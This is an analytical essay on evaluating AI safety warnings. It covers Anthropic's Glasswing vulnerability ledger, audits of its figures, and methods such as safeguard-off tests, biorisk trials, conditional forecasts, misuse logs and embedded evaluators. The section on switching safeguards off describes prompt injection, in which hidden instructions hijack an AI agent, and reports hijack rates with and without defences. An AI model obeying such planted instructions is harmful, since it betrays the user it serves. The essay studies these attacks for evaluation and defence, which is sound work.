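The White House had drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that most of the leaked draft concerned the government's own defences, and that it explicitly ruled out a compulsory licence. They call the draft order about as mild as a serious response could be.

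Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony and one day after the Reuters analysis, but the reporting points to causes other than the analysis. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had telephoned him, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI. Sacks feared that a voluntary scheme would slow releases and that a later government would make it compulsory. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

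The closest thing to evidence that alarm had faded is an unnamed source's remark in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) that the order was "unnecessary" and "just something doomers wanted". But the same source said the main reason for the order's derailment was Trump's dislike of regulation, which long predated Mythos.

Other officials were still worried. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was privately alarmed at how slowly the work was going. Sacks objected to the response to Mythos, but in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, he gave the model as his example of a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities".

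Trump signed a new version on 2 June. In *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, LaCasse found it almost identical to the draft, except that the testing period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter period and keeping the scheme voluntary. The agencies finished their testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it.

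The prevention paradox explains little of this. Lobbying and competition with China would probably have weakened the order even if everyone in the White House had been as worried as Bessent. The government also does not seem to have stopped worrying. After Anthropic released its next models in June, the government took the far stronger step of issuing an export control directive to suspend all access to them, according to Anthropic.

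### How the disclosure ledger works

On 22 May Anthropic launched a public dashboard and a ledger of the flaws its models had found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The ledger has to let outsiders verify when Anthropic found each flaw without revealing details that would help attackers before the flaw is fixed.

Anthropic's solution is to publish a hash, a string of characters that a formula produces from a written description of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, and changing one letter of the description produces a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can run the formula on it and check that the result matches the hash. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic explains the procedure and promises never to remove a hash.

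A matching hash proves that the description existed by the time Anthropic published the hash, but it is not evidence that the flaw was dangerous or that anyone would have attacked it. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, so the date listed for a finding can be earlier than any date an outsider can confirm.

The dashboard counts findings at several stages. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

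| Stage | What Anthropic counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, or "candidate" | Any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, before anyone checks it | 37,966 |
| Reviewed finding | One that an outside security firm has examined | 6,376 |
| Confirmed finding | One that the firm judged real, even if somebody already knew about it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it | 6,009 |
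| Disclosure | A report sent to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fix, or "patched upstream" | A repair that the maintainers released after the report | 629 |

Not every finding goes through these steps in order. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Thousands of confirmed findings had not gone out through the security firms, partly because the firms and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report them. Even when a fix is available, it protects users only after they install it.

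### VulnCheck's audit

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had been following the project since April. In November, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compared the 37,966 findings with the 217 that the ledger marked as fixed, and said this looked like "a staggering failure". In two months Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Garrity also searched public records for vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found 442 in CVE, the standard catalogue, or about 0.5 per cent of all those published that year. Attackers were known to have exploited two of them.

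Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 fixes, almost three times the ledger's 217. This may be partly because a flaw's details stay out of the ledger until its disclosure period ends, while the dashboard can include the repair at once. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. Over the following two months, the dashboard total rose by 208 and the ledger total by 15, so repairs had not stalled as badly as his comparison suggests.

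Dividing 217 by 37,966 is also unfair to the maintainers, who had never received most of those findings. They had fixed 629 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic reported to them, or about 12 per cent, which is still low. At the pace of September and October, fixing the other 4,458 would take about three and a half years even if no new reports arrived, though some of those findings will turn out to need no fix.

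Anthropic's most favourable figure, a 94.2 per cent confirmation rate, covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. Anthropic prioritised the findings that looked most serious, so the rate may be lower among the rest. A confirmed bug may also matter very little. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

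By November, curl's maintainers had judged 25 of the 34 published reports on their software. They found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and classed the other six as low in severity. The rejection rate is probably lower for other software, because unusually many people and tools had already searched curl for flaws. But the curl figures show why a confirmation rate from security firms cannot replace the maintainers' own judgement.

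Both counts leave out most of the work Anthropic's partners did on their own software. In its update of 22 May, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It withheld the details to protect users and gave no total for repairs. Mozilla, one of the partners, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than the ledger listed as fixed for all other open-source projects by November.

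In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but objected to the secrecy. He wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was in effect saying "trust us". Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but that reason is much weaker for a count of how many flaws each partner has repaired, which would give attackers little help.

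Every organization supplying these counts has a commercial interest in how they look. Anthropic charges for Mythos and for Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code, and it engaged the six firms that confirm its findings. The partners gain from appearing well protected. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers are using, which is worth more if most newly found flaws turn out not to matter. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and anyone can check the published entries, but they are a reason to be more careful with how each side describes its numbers than with the numbers themselves.

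### Three readings of the same numbers

The figures from November fit at least three explanations. The warning may have been a false alarm because attackers had little use for the flaws Mythos found. Glasswing may have averted harm by getting dangerous flaws repaired in time. Or the danger may only have been postponed, because the flaws are real, most remain unrepaired, and attackers have not yet exploited them.

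| Evidence | If it was a false alarm | If harm was averted | If the danger was postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers exploited 2 of 442 catalogued flaws | The flaws were of little use to them | Repairs arrived first | Attackers have not reached them yet |
| Firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed | Most were real but harmless bugs | Many were real dangers | Many still are |
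| Maintainers fixed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws | They saw no urgency | The 629 must have included most of the dangerous ones | Most of the danger remains |
| Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox version | Older tools would have found those that mattered | Attackers lost 271 possible routes | Firefox is safer, but less well-staffed projects are not |

The low number of exploited flaws fits all three columns, so it cannot help anyone choose among them. Two is also not unusually low, because attackers exploit only a small share of catalogued vulnerabilities in any year. If that share were 1 per cent, we would expect four or five of the 442 to be exploited, and the probability of two or fewer would be about 18 per cent.

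The 442 vulnerabilities are also a poor sample for this purpose. A vulnerability usually enters the public catalogue at about the time someone fixes it, so most of those listed no longer threaten anyone who installs updates. Anthropic is worried about the thousands that remain undisclosed. If a criminal independently found one of those and used it quietly, Garrity's count would not include it until somebody noticed the attack and matched it to a published entry.

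One of the two exploited flaws, in the publishing platform Ghost, let a stranger read a website's whole database. That flaw was plainly useful to attackers, so it counts against the strongest version of the false alarm reading.

The low number of fixes is more informative, because a repair programme can avert harm only through repairs. If every reported flaw carried the same risk and every user installed every update, the 629 fixes would have removed about 12 per cent of the danger from those flaws, an e of 0.12 in the earlier formula. An e that low could not explain why a serious danger produced so little visible harm. Anyone who says that Glasswing prevented a wave of attacks must therefore show that the maintainers fixed the worst flaws first, or that the partners' unpublished repairs prevented most of the harm.

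Either could be true. Apple and Microsoft make software for billions of devices, so a few repairs there may matter more than hundreds in obscure projects. But the public data do not show this, and the available figures on severity are not encouraging. By May, maintainers had patched 75 (about 14 per cent) of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic gave three explanations: the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and many were so overloaded that a few had asked it to slow down. By November, the 90-day period could explain only why more recently reported bugs remained unpatched.

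It is much easier to defend the more modest claim that Project Glasswing fixed hundreds of real vulnerabilities in open-source software and several hundred more in at least one major browser, and that some of these would probably have been useful to attackers. In September Garrity counted 18 flaws that other people had patched before Anthropic reported them. He fairly criticized the slow reporting, but his count also shows that people without Anthropic's list were finding the same flaws, as attackers could have done.

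Limiting access to the model was a separate safeguard, and neither the ledger nor the audit measures its effect. For two months, criminals could not use Mythos unless they stole it or got access through a partner. Whether that prevented any attacks depends on how much more they would have done with Mythos than they did with the models they had.

### From June to December 2026

The restriction did not last long. Anthropic wrote on 22 May, and again on 2 June, that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class, but it released one on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5, came with new guardrails, while vetted users could get Mythos 5 without the restrictions. A reader could conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated in May or lowered its standards by June. It may also have finished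 the guardrails in the meantime, but a company that changes its public position in a week should expect questions. In October, Anthropic widened access again, with three levels for security professionals.

Attackers were adopting AI too, though mostly not these models. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws. Google reported in November that state-backed and criminal groups were using teams of AI agents in real intrusions. According to Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), one such system exploited flaws without human input, but those flaws already had patches.

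That month Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks by people using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of the increase may reflect investigators looking harder for AI, but organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents.

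*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the British agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", which matters for judging Anthropic's warning. Attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models, or with access from illegal resellers, to do familiar things faster. The most prominent framework was Artex, whose designers meant it for testing defences.

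Artex was removed from GitHub, a code-sharing site, too late to contain it. Researchers later counted 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). An exposed panel doesn't show that an attack took place, and some may belong to researchers or defenders, but this is still a rare case in which outsiders can see a safeguard fail.

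These attacks confirm the broad part of the April warning, that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent. They don't fit well with the part that made Mythos famous, the discovery of unknown flaws in the world's most important software. The main exception is the crime group that Google described in May. Finding unknown flaws would not have stopped the autumn's attackers, who used known ones, and keeping Mythos private could not have stopped people using other models.

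They also make the gap between releasing a fix and installing it look more dangerous. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, so each of the 629 fixes may briefly increase the risk for anyone slow to update.

By early December the evidence fitted a postponed danger better than either of the other readings, though not by much. Anthropic's forecast that many rivals would have such models within 6 to 12 months runs until June 2027, and each reading implies a different outcome once they do. If the danger was only postponed, attackers should start using many previously unknown flaws. If Mythos was a false alarm, they should keep to already known weaknesses even with better tools. If the repairs averted harm, software such as Firefox should fare noticeably better than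 similar programs whose maintainers never worked through their reports.

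## Ways to document what AI safeguards prevented

Anthropic's Glasswing ledger counts repaired flaws, but nobody knows how many attacks those repairs stopped. AI researchers have four ways to compare, at least in part, what happens with and without a safeguard. They can switch it off in a test, run a randomised trial, ask forecasters about both situations in advance, or log the attempts it caught.

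### Switching the safeguard off

Developers can run the same attack on the same model with and without a safeguard and record how often the attack succeeds. Comparing the two success rates gives e, the share of the danger that the safeguard removes, for one kind of attack in one setting.

The best published examples concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reviewed the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic published in May 2026. Professional testers attacked the model ten times in each of 129 web environments. When the model reasoned step by step before acting, they hijacked it in 31.5 per cent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them.

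Other tests give very different values of e:

| Test | Attacks that succeed without safeguards | With safeguards | Share removed (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 browsing the web, one attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Opus 4.8 writing code, one attempt | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer's screen, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 27% |
| Meta's defences on a public set of 97 tasks | 17.6% | 1.75% | 90% |

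The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from an earlier system card, suggest how much an attacker can gain from persistence. If each attempt on a protected browser agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Without safeguards, success over 200 attempts would be almost certain, so e falls from 98 per cent to 37 per cent. A company that publishes only the single-attempt figure will overstate its protection against persistent attackers.

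According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even this result leaves some doubt, because if attacks worked in 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

Switching off the filters also leaves the model's safety training in place, so the comparison doesn't measure what that training prevents. To measure the effect of both, developers need a version of the model with less of the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of such a "helpful-only" version, which planned and ran a simulated influence campaign. Few outsiders could repeat that test, because companies have good reasons not to share such models.

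A test also cannot show how many people would have attacked in real life. Measuring that would require comparing groups of actual users with different safeguards. Some comparisons already exist by accident. Developers who build directly on Opus 4.8 do not get the safeguards that protect Anthropic's own browser product, though they may add their own. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. But Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 only to people it has vetted, so a low rate of misuse there could reflect the choice of users rather than a low level of danger.

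Comparing companies is even harder. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5's resistance to attacks OpenAI already knew about, 0.963 out of 1. Google published no rate for Gemini 3. VentureBeat concludes that no common standard exists, so readers cannot use one company's model as an unprotected baseline for another's.

A fair record would also include the safeguards' mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the filters will keep blocking some harmless requests. Anyone judging whether a safeguard was proportionate needs to know how many harmless requests it blocked as well as how many attacks it stopped.

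### Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous things

A filter on biological questions prevents harm only if the model would otherwise have helped someone cause it. A randomised trial can test this by giving AI to some people and not to others, then recording how many in each group complete a task. In the formula from earlier, the result is evidence about p, the chance of harm without safeguards.

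*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this type. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory work used a virus not known to cause disease. All participants could search the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

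Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial tested models without safety classifiers. If those models gave novices little help in mid-2025, adding classifiers to them cannot have prevented much harm from novices. A company that cited a year without an AI-assisted outbreak as proof that its classifiers worked would have to explain this result. The people who commissioned the research were worried about biological risk, and they published a result that counts against the simplest version of that worry.

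This result doesn't refute the warning, though. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it, a ratio of 2.25. So few people succeeded that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The experts were wrong about how many people would succeed, but the main result cannot rule out the effect they expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

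Other measurements favoured AI slightly. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

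The trial also went out of date quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The trial tested novices using 2025 models, so its result is weak evidence against that claim, but it gives critics a good reason to ask for a new trial instead of accepting the company's judgement.

A trial with a third group, whose members used AI with the filters on, would measure both the danger and the effect of the safeguard. It still could not cover the most important cases, because researchers cannot ask people to make a real pathogen and skilled groups with bad intentions will not volunteer. It also would not measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

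### Forecasts with and without safeguards

When nobody can test what a safeguard prevented, forecasters can estimate it. Researchers ask them how likely a harm is under several conditions, with and without particular safeguards, and record the answers in advance.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported answers from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert gave these probabilities:

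| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and defend the models against users trying to get round the safety rules, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that these measures together would remove 68 per cent of the total risk, or 89 per cent of the risk that AI added.

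A defender of safeguards can be held to these numbers, but the outcome in 2028 will barely test them. If the risk is 1.25 per cent a year without the safeguards and 0.4 per cent with them, a year without an epidemic is almost equally likely either way. It would take about 350 such years to produce odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure.

The steps leading to the harm are easier to check. Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The people who made predictions for Hong's trial instead overestimated AI's help, expecting far more novices to succeed with it than actually did.

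Both mistakes affect the 1.5 per cent figure. Its condition came true early, but the laboratory trial included o3, and people who had it did not complete the core tasks more often. High scores on a written test may therefore raise the risk by less than the experts assumed when they chose that figure. Hardly anyone could have noticed this if the forecasters had given a single probability of disaster without saying what it depended on.

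### Logs of near misses and stopped misuse

Airlines had to learn to record near misses. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

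The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA usually waives the penalty if someone promptly reports an unintentional violation. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

A near miss is most informative when investigators can match it with an accident, as they could with the two flights. The TWA crash showed what the United flight had avoided by luck. Most near-miss reports have no matching accident. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and a rise may only mean that more pilots trust the system.

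AI companies keep logs of misuse. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to the news site The Record, the Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media seemed to attract little attention.

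This is good evidence that people were trying to misuse the model, which a critic of AI warnings might otherwise doubt, but poor evidence that the bans prevented harm. The hundred articles appeared before the bans, and the operators combined ChatGPT with older methods they could keep using. Nobody outside the campaigns knows whether the operators stopped, switched to another model or hired writers. A more useful log entry would record how far the attempt got, what stopped it and what the same people did next.

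Logs can also change because a company has become better at detecting misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after replying. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. An outsider who saw a jump in Anthropic's figures that summer could not have told whether misuse had increased or detection had improved.

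If two detection methods work independently, researchers can estimate how many cases both missed, as ecologists do when they count fish by catching, marking and recatching them. Suppose one method finds 200 harmful campaigns, another finds 150, and 120 appear on both lists. The second method found 120 of the first method's 200, or 60 per cent. If its 150 finds are also 60 per cent of all campaigns, there were 250 in total. The two lists together contain 230, so both methods missed about 20. Two detectors from the same company probably share some blind spots, in which case the true number missed is higher.

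The opposite mistake, counting harmless activity as danger, can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5 their method catches 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, the method would flag 780 of those and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 13 in every 14 flags would be mistakes. Human reviewers can sort them out, but a company that announced 10,770 "threats detected" would be greatly exaggerating the danger, even though its count of flags was accurate.

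### A model conditional warning

All these records are more useful if someone has said beforehand what they should show. The tester in the water plant example could have written this:

> If the company releases this model on 1 March 2027 without the filter, there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody will use code it writes to stop the pumps at a water plant by 1 March 2028. With the filter, the chance is 4 per cent. We will call this warning a false alarm if the unfiltered model's code fails on test copies of the pump controls from all twenty plants on our list, or if an equally capable model is on sale without a filter for the whole year and nobody uses it to stop a plant's pumps.

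The tester's warning includes the safeguard, the probability, the deadline and two results that would be evidence against the warning. Either result can occur even if the company adds the filter, so the managers do not have to endanger anyone to find out whether the tester was right.

The second result is a harsh test because, even if the tester's 80 per cent estimate is correct, there is a one-in-five chance of a year without an attack. The tester would then have to admit to a false alarm, even though the absence of an attack was luck. A cautious tester could ask for a longer period or several unfiltered models, but would have to do so before the year begins, because a critic will reasonably distrust any later extension.

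Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as "equally capable", perhaps a score on a named test, and who will investigate any stoppage. Otherwise the tester can dismiss an inconvenient model as too weak, and the company can blame a real attack on a faulty valve. If the details would help criminals, the tester can publish a hash of them first, as Anthropic does for unrepaired flaws, and reveal the text later.

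### Scoring a forecast whose condition never came true

Suppose the company adds the filter and nothing happens. The Brier score, the usual way to score a probability forecast, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25. The tester's 4 per cent forecast scores 0.04 squared, or 0.0016. The 80 per cent forecast gets no score, because it applied only if the company did not add the filter.

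Epidemiologists faced this problem during the pandemic. The US Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, asked teams of modellers to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, explains that each round usually varied two things, such as the vaccination rate and the arrival of a new variant. Each had two possibilities, which made four scenarios, and every team had to give a range of outcomes for all four. At most one scenario could turn out close to the truth.

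Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored nearly 1.8 million of these projections. Their method separates two ways of being wrong:

1. They compared each scenario's assumptions with what later happened, such as how many people got vaccinated and which variants spread.
2. They identified the scenarios and weeks in which the assumptions were close to reality.
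3. For those weeks, they checked the projections against the real numbers. If a team gives 95 per cent ranges, for example, about 95 per cent of the results should fall inside them.

Scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unexpected variant overtook them. During that time, the teams' combined projection was more reliable than any single team's, and its ranges contained the actual outcome about as often as they should have. When a projection failed after that, it was often because the scenario no longer matched reality rather than because the model was flawed.

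AI forecasters could copy this by giving probabilities for four situations: with and without the filter, and with and without a rival model that anyone can download. Only one will occur in any year, but over many warnings and companies the forecasters would build a track record in several of them. That record would lend some credibility to their forecasts for situations that did not occur and so could not be scored.

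An accurate forecast of the world with safeguards lends more support to an estimate of the world without them if the same reasoning produced both. A model can describe the first world accurately and still be badly wrong about the second, which was the worry about Imperial College's lockdown model. The Hub's scenarios also differed modestly from one another, whereas a world without any AI safeguards could be very different from one with them.

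If companies always add the filter after a frightening warning, nobody can score the 80 per cent forecast, so a dishonest tester could have written 99 per cent without risking a worse score. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011) that, to reward honest forecasts about every option, a decision-maker has to leave some chance of choosing each one. Scores for the rarely chosen options must then count for more. If the company leaves the filter off in a random 5 per cent of cases and multiplies the scores from those cases by 20, the forecast for the unfiltered system counts as much on average as if the company had tested it every time.

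Leaving 5 per cent of water plants without a safeguard as a comparison group would be indefensible, but a similar test could be reasonable for minor harms such as spam. Companies already test product changes on random groups of users. Forecasting spam well would not make someone an authority on sabotage, but it would mean their forecasts had been tested in public and could have been proved wrong.

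### Why nobody can measure an averted catastrophe

Even combined, these methods cannot directly count the catastrophes that safeguards prevented. Researchers have only one world to study, so they cannot randomly assign safeguards to half of it and compare the results. They can run tests with the safeguards off only in a laboratory, and checking a forecast of a rare event could take centuries of data.

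Researchers can break a catastrophe into steps and measure some of them. For an AI-assisted epidemic, somebody must want to cause one, get useful help from a model, succeed in the laboratory, release the pathogen and overwhelm the public health response. Misuse logs give a rough idea of whether people want to cause an epidemic. Testing a model with its filters switched off helps measure how useful its help would be, and a randomised trial helps measure success in the laboratory.

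Multiplying the five estimates together also compounds their errors. Suppose each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final figure could typically be about 12 times too high or too low. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, perhaps because the same worried experts supplied every number, the final figure could be off by a factor of 243. A range for averted deaths that reflects this uncertainty might then run from hundreds to tens of millions.

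Counting minor and major incidents together can also give a false picture of how well safeguards stop the major ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 small incidents and two large ones, a complete log would show that safeguards stopped 98.9 per cent of incidents, even though one of the two large ones got through.

For the most extreme warnings, people disagree even about the list of steps. Chemists understood ozone better than anyone understands how a superintelligent system would behave, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such a system would make no clumsy early attempts, there will be no near misses to log. Records can still test Yudkowsky and Soares's more modest claims about present-day models, but a log of blocked phishing emails is not evidence that safeguards averted human extinction.

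### Who keeps the record

Aviation's reporting system works partly because NASA runs it. Pilots would be less candid with the FAA, which can take away their licences, and airlines have a reason to make themselves look safe. In AI, the company that built the safeguard usually also decides what to count, counts it and publishes the total.

Companies may be tempted to inflate the number of attacks they blocked to make their safeguards look necessary, or to undercount near misses that could frighten customers and attract lawsuits. To make the count more credible, a company could publish its definition of a stopped attack in advance, report the total number of requests alongside the count, and let an outsider check a random sample.

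Outside funding creates similar worries. Hong's trial received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and from Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risk. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But the researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began, so readers would have noticed if either funder had persuaded them to replace it.

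Outside reviewers have found fault with a company's account of its safety at least once. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little danger of automating AI research in a catastrophic way. METR judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the section.

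METR's access has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, and that the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

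That last power mattered within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves.

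OpenAI has kept tighter control. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

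The terms for evaluators embedded at OpenAI vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI redact confidential evidence but not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

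Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce, a non-profit, takes no payment. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. But the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is unfortunate for a record of averted harm, because it can hide the flaws that developers catch before release.

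Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

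Even the best of these arrangements has a different purpose from aviation's. The evaluators mostly test whether a model is dangerous and whether monitoring would catch it. None of the announced projects is meant to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevented. Evaluators with this access could do so if asked, for instance by judging how many of a random sample of blocked requests were real attacks.

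### Do records persuade anyone?

A reliable record of what safeguards prevented may still fail to change anyone's mind. In the closest experiments, researchers showed people the diseases that vaccines prevent. In *Countering antivaccination attitudes* (2015), Horne, Powell and colleagues gave some of their 315 participants photographs of children with measles, mumps and rubella, a mother's account of her child's measles, and warnings about the diseases. Those participants became more favourable to vaccines than people who read a correction of the myth that vaccines cause autism or an unrelated text.

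A year earlier, however, *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) had found that none of four messages made American parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. The study divided 1,759 parents into groups and tested a written description of the diseases, photographs of sick children, a dramatic story about a baby with measles, and a correction of the myth that vaccines cause autism. The story increased belief that the vaccine had serious side effects, perhaps because any frightening material made parents think about danger.

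The two experiments measured different things, and people can think better of vaccines without changing what they intend to do. Both experiments showed participants what the disease looks like rather than how many cases the vaccine had stopped. The results give little support to the idea that vivid pictures of the averted harm will work by themselves, and they are a reason to test a record on its audience before relying on it.

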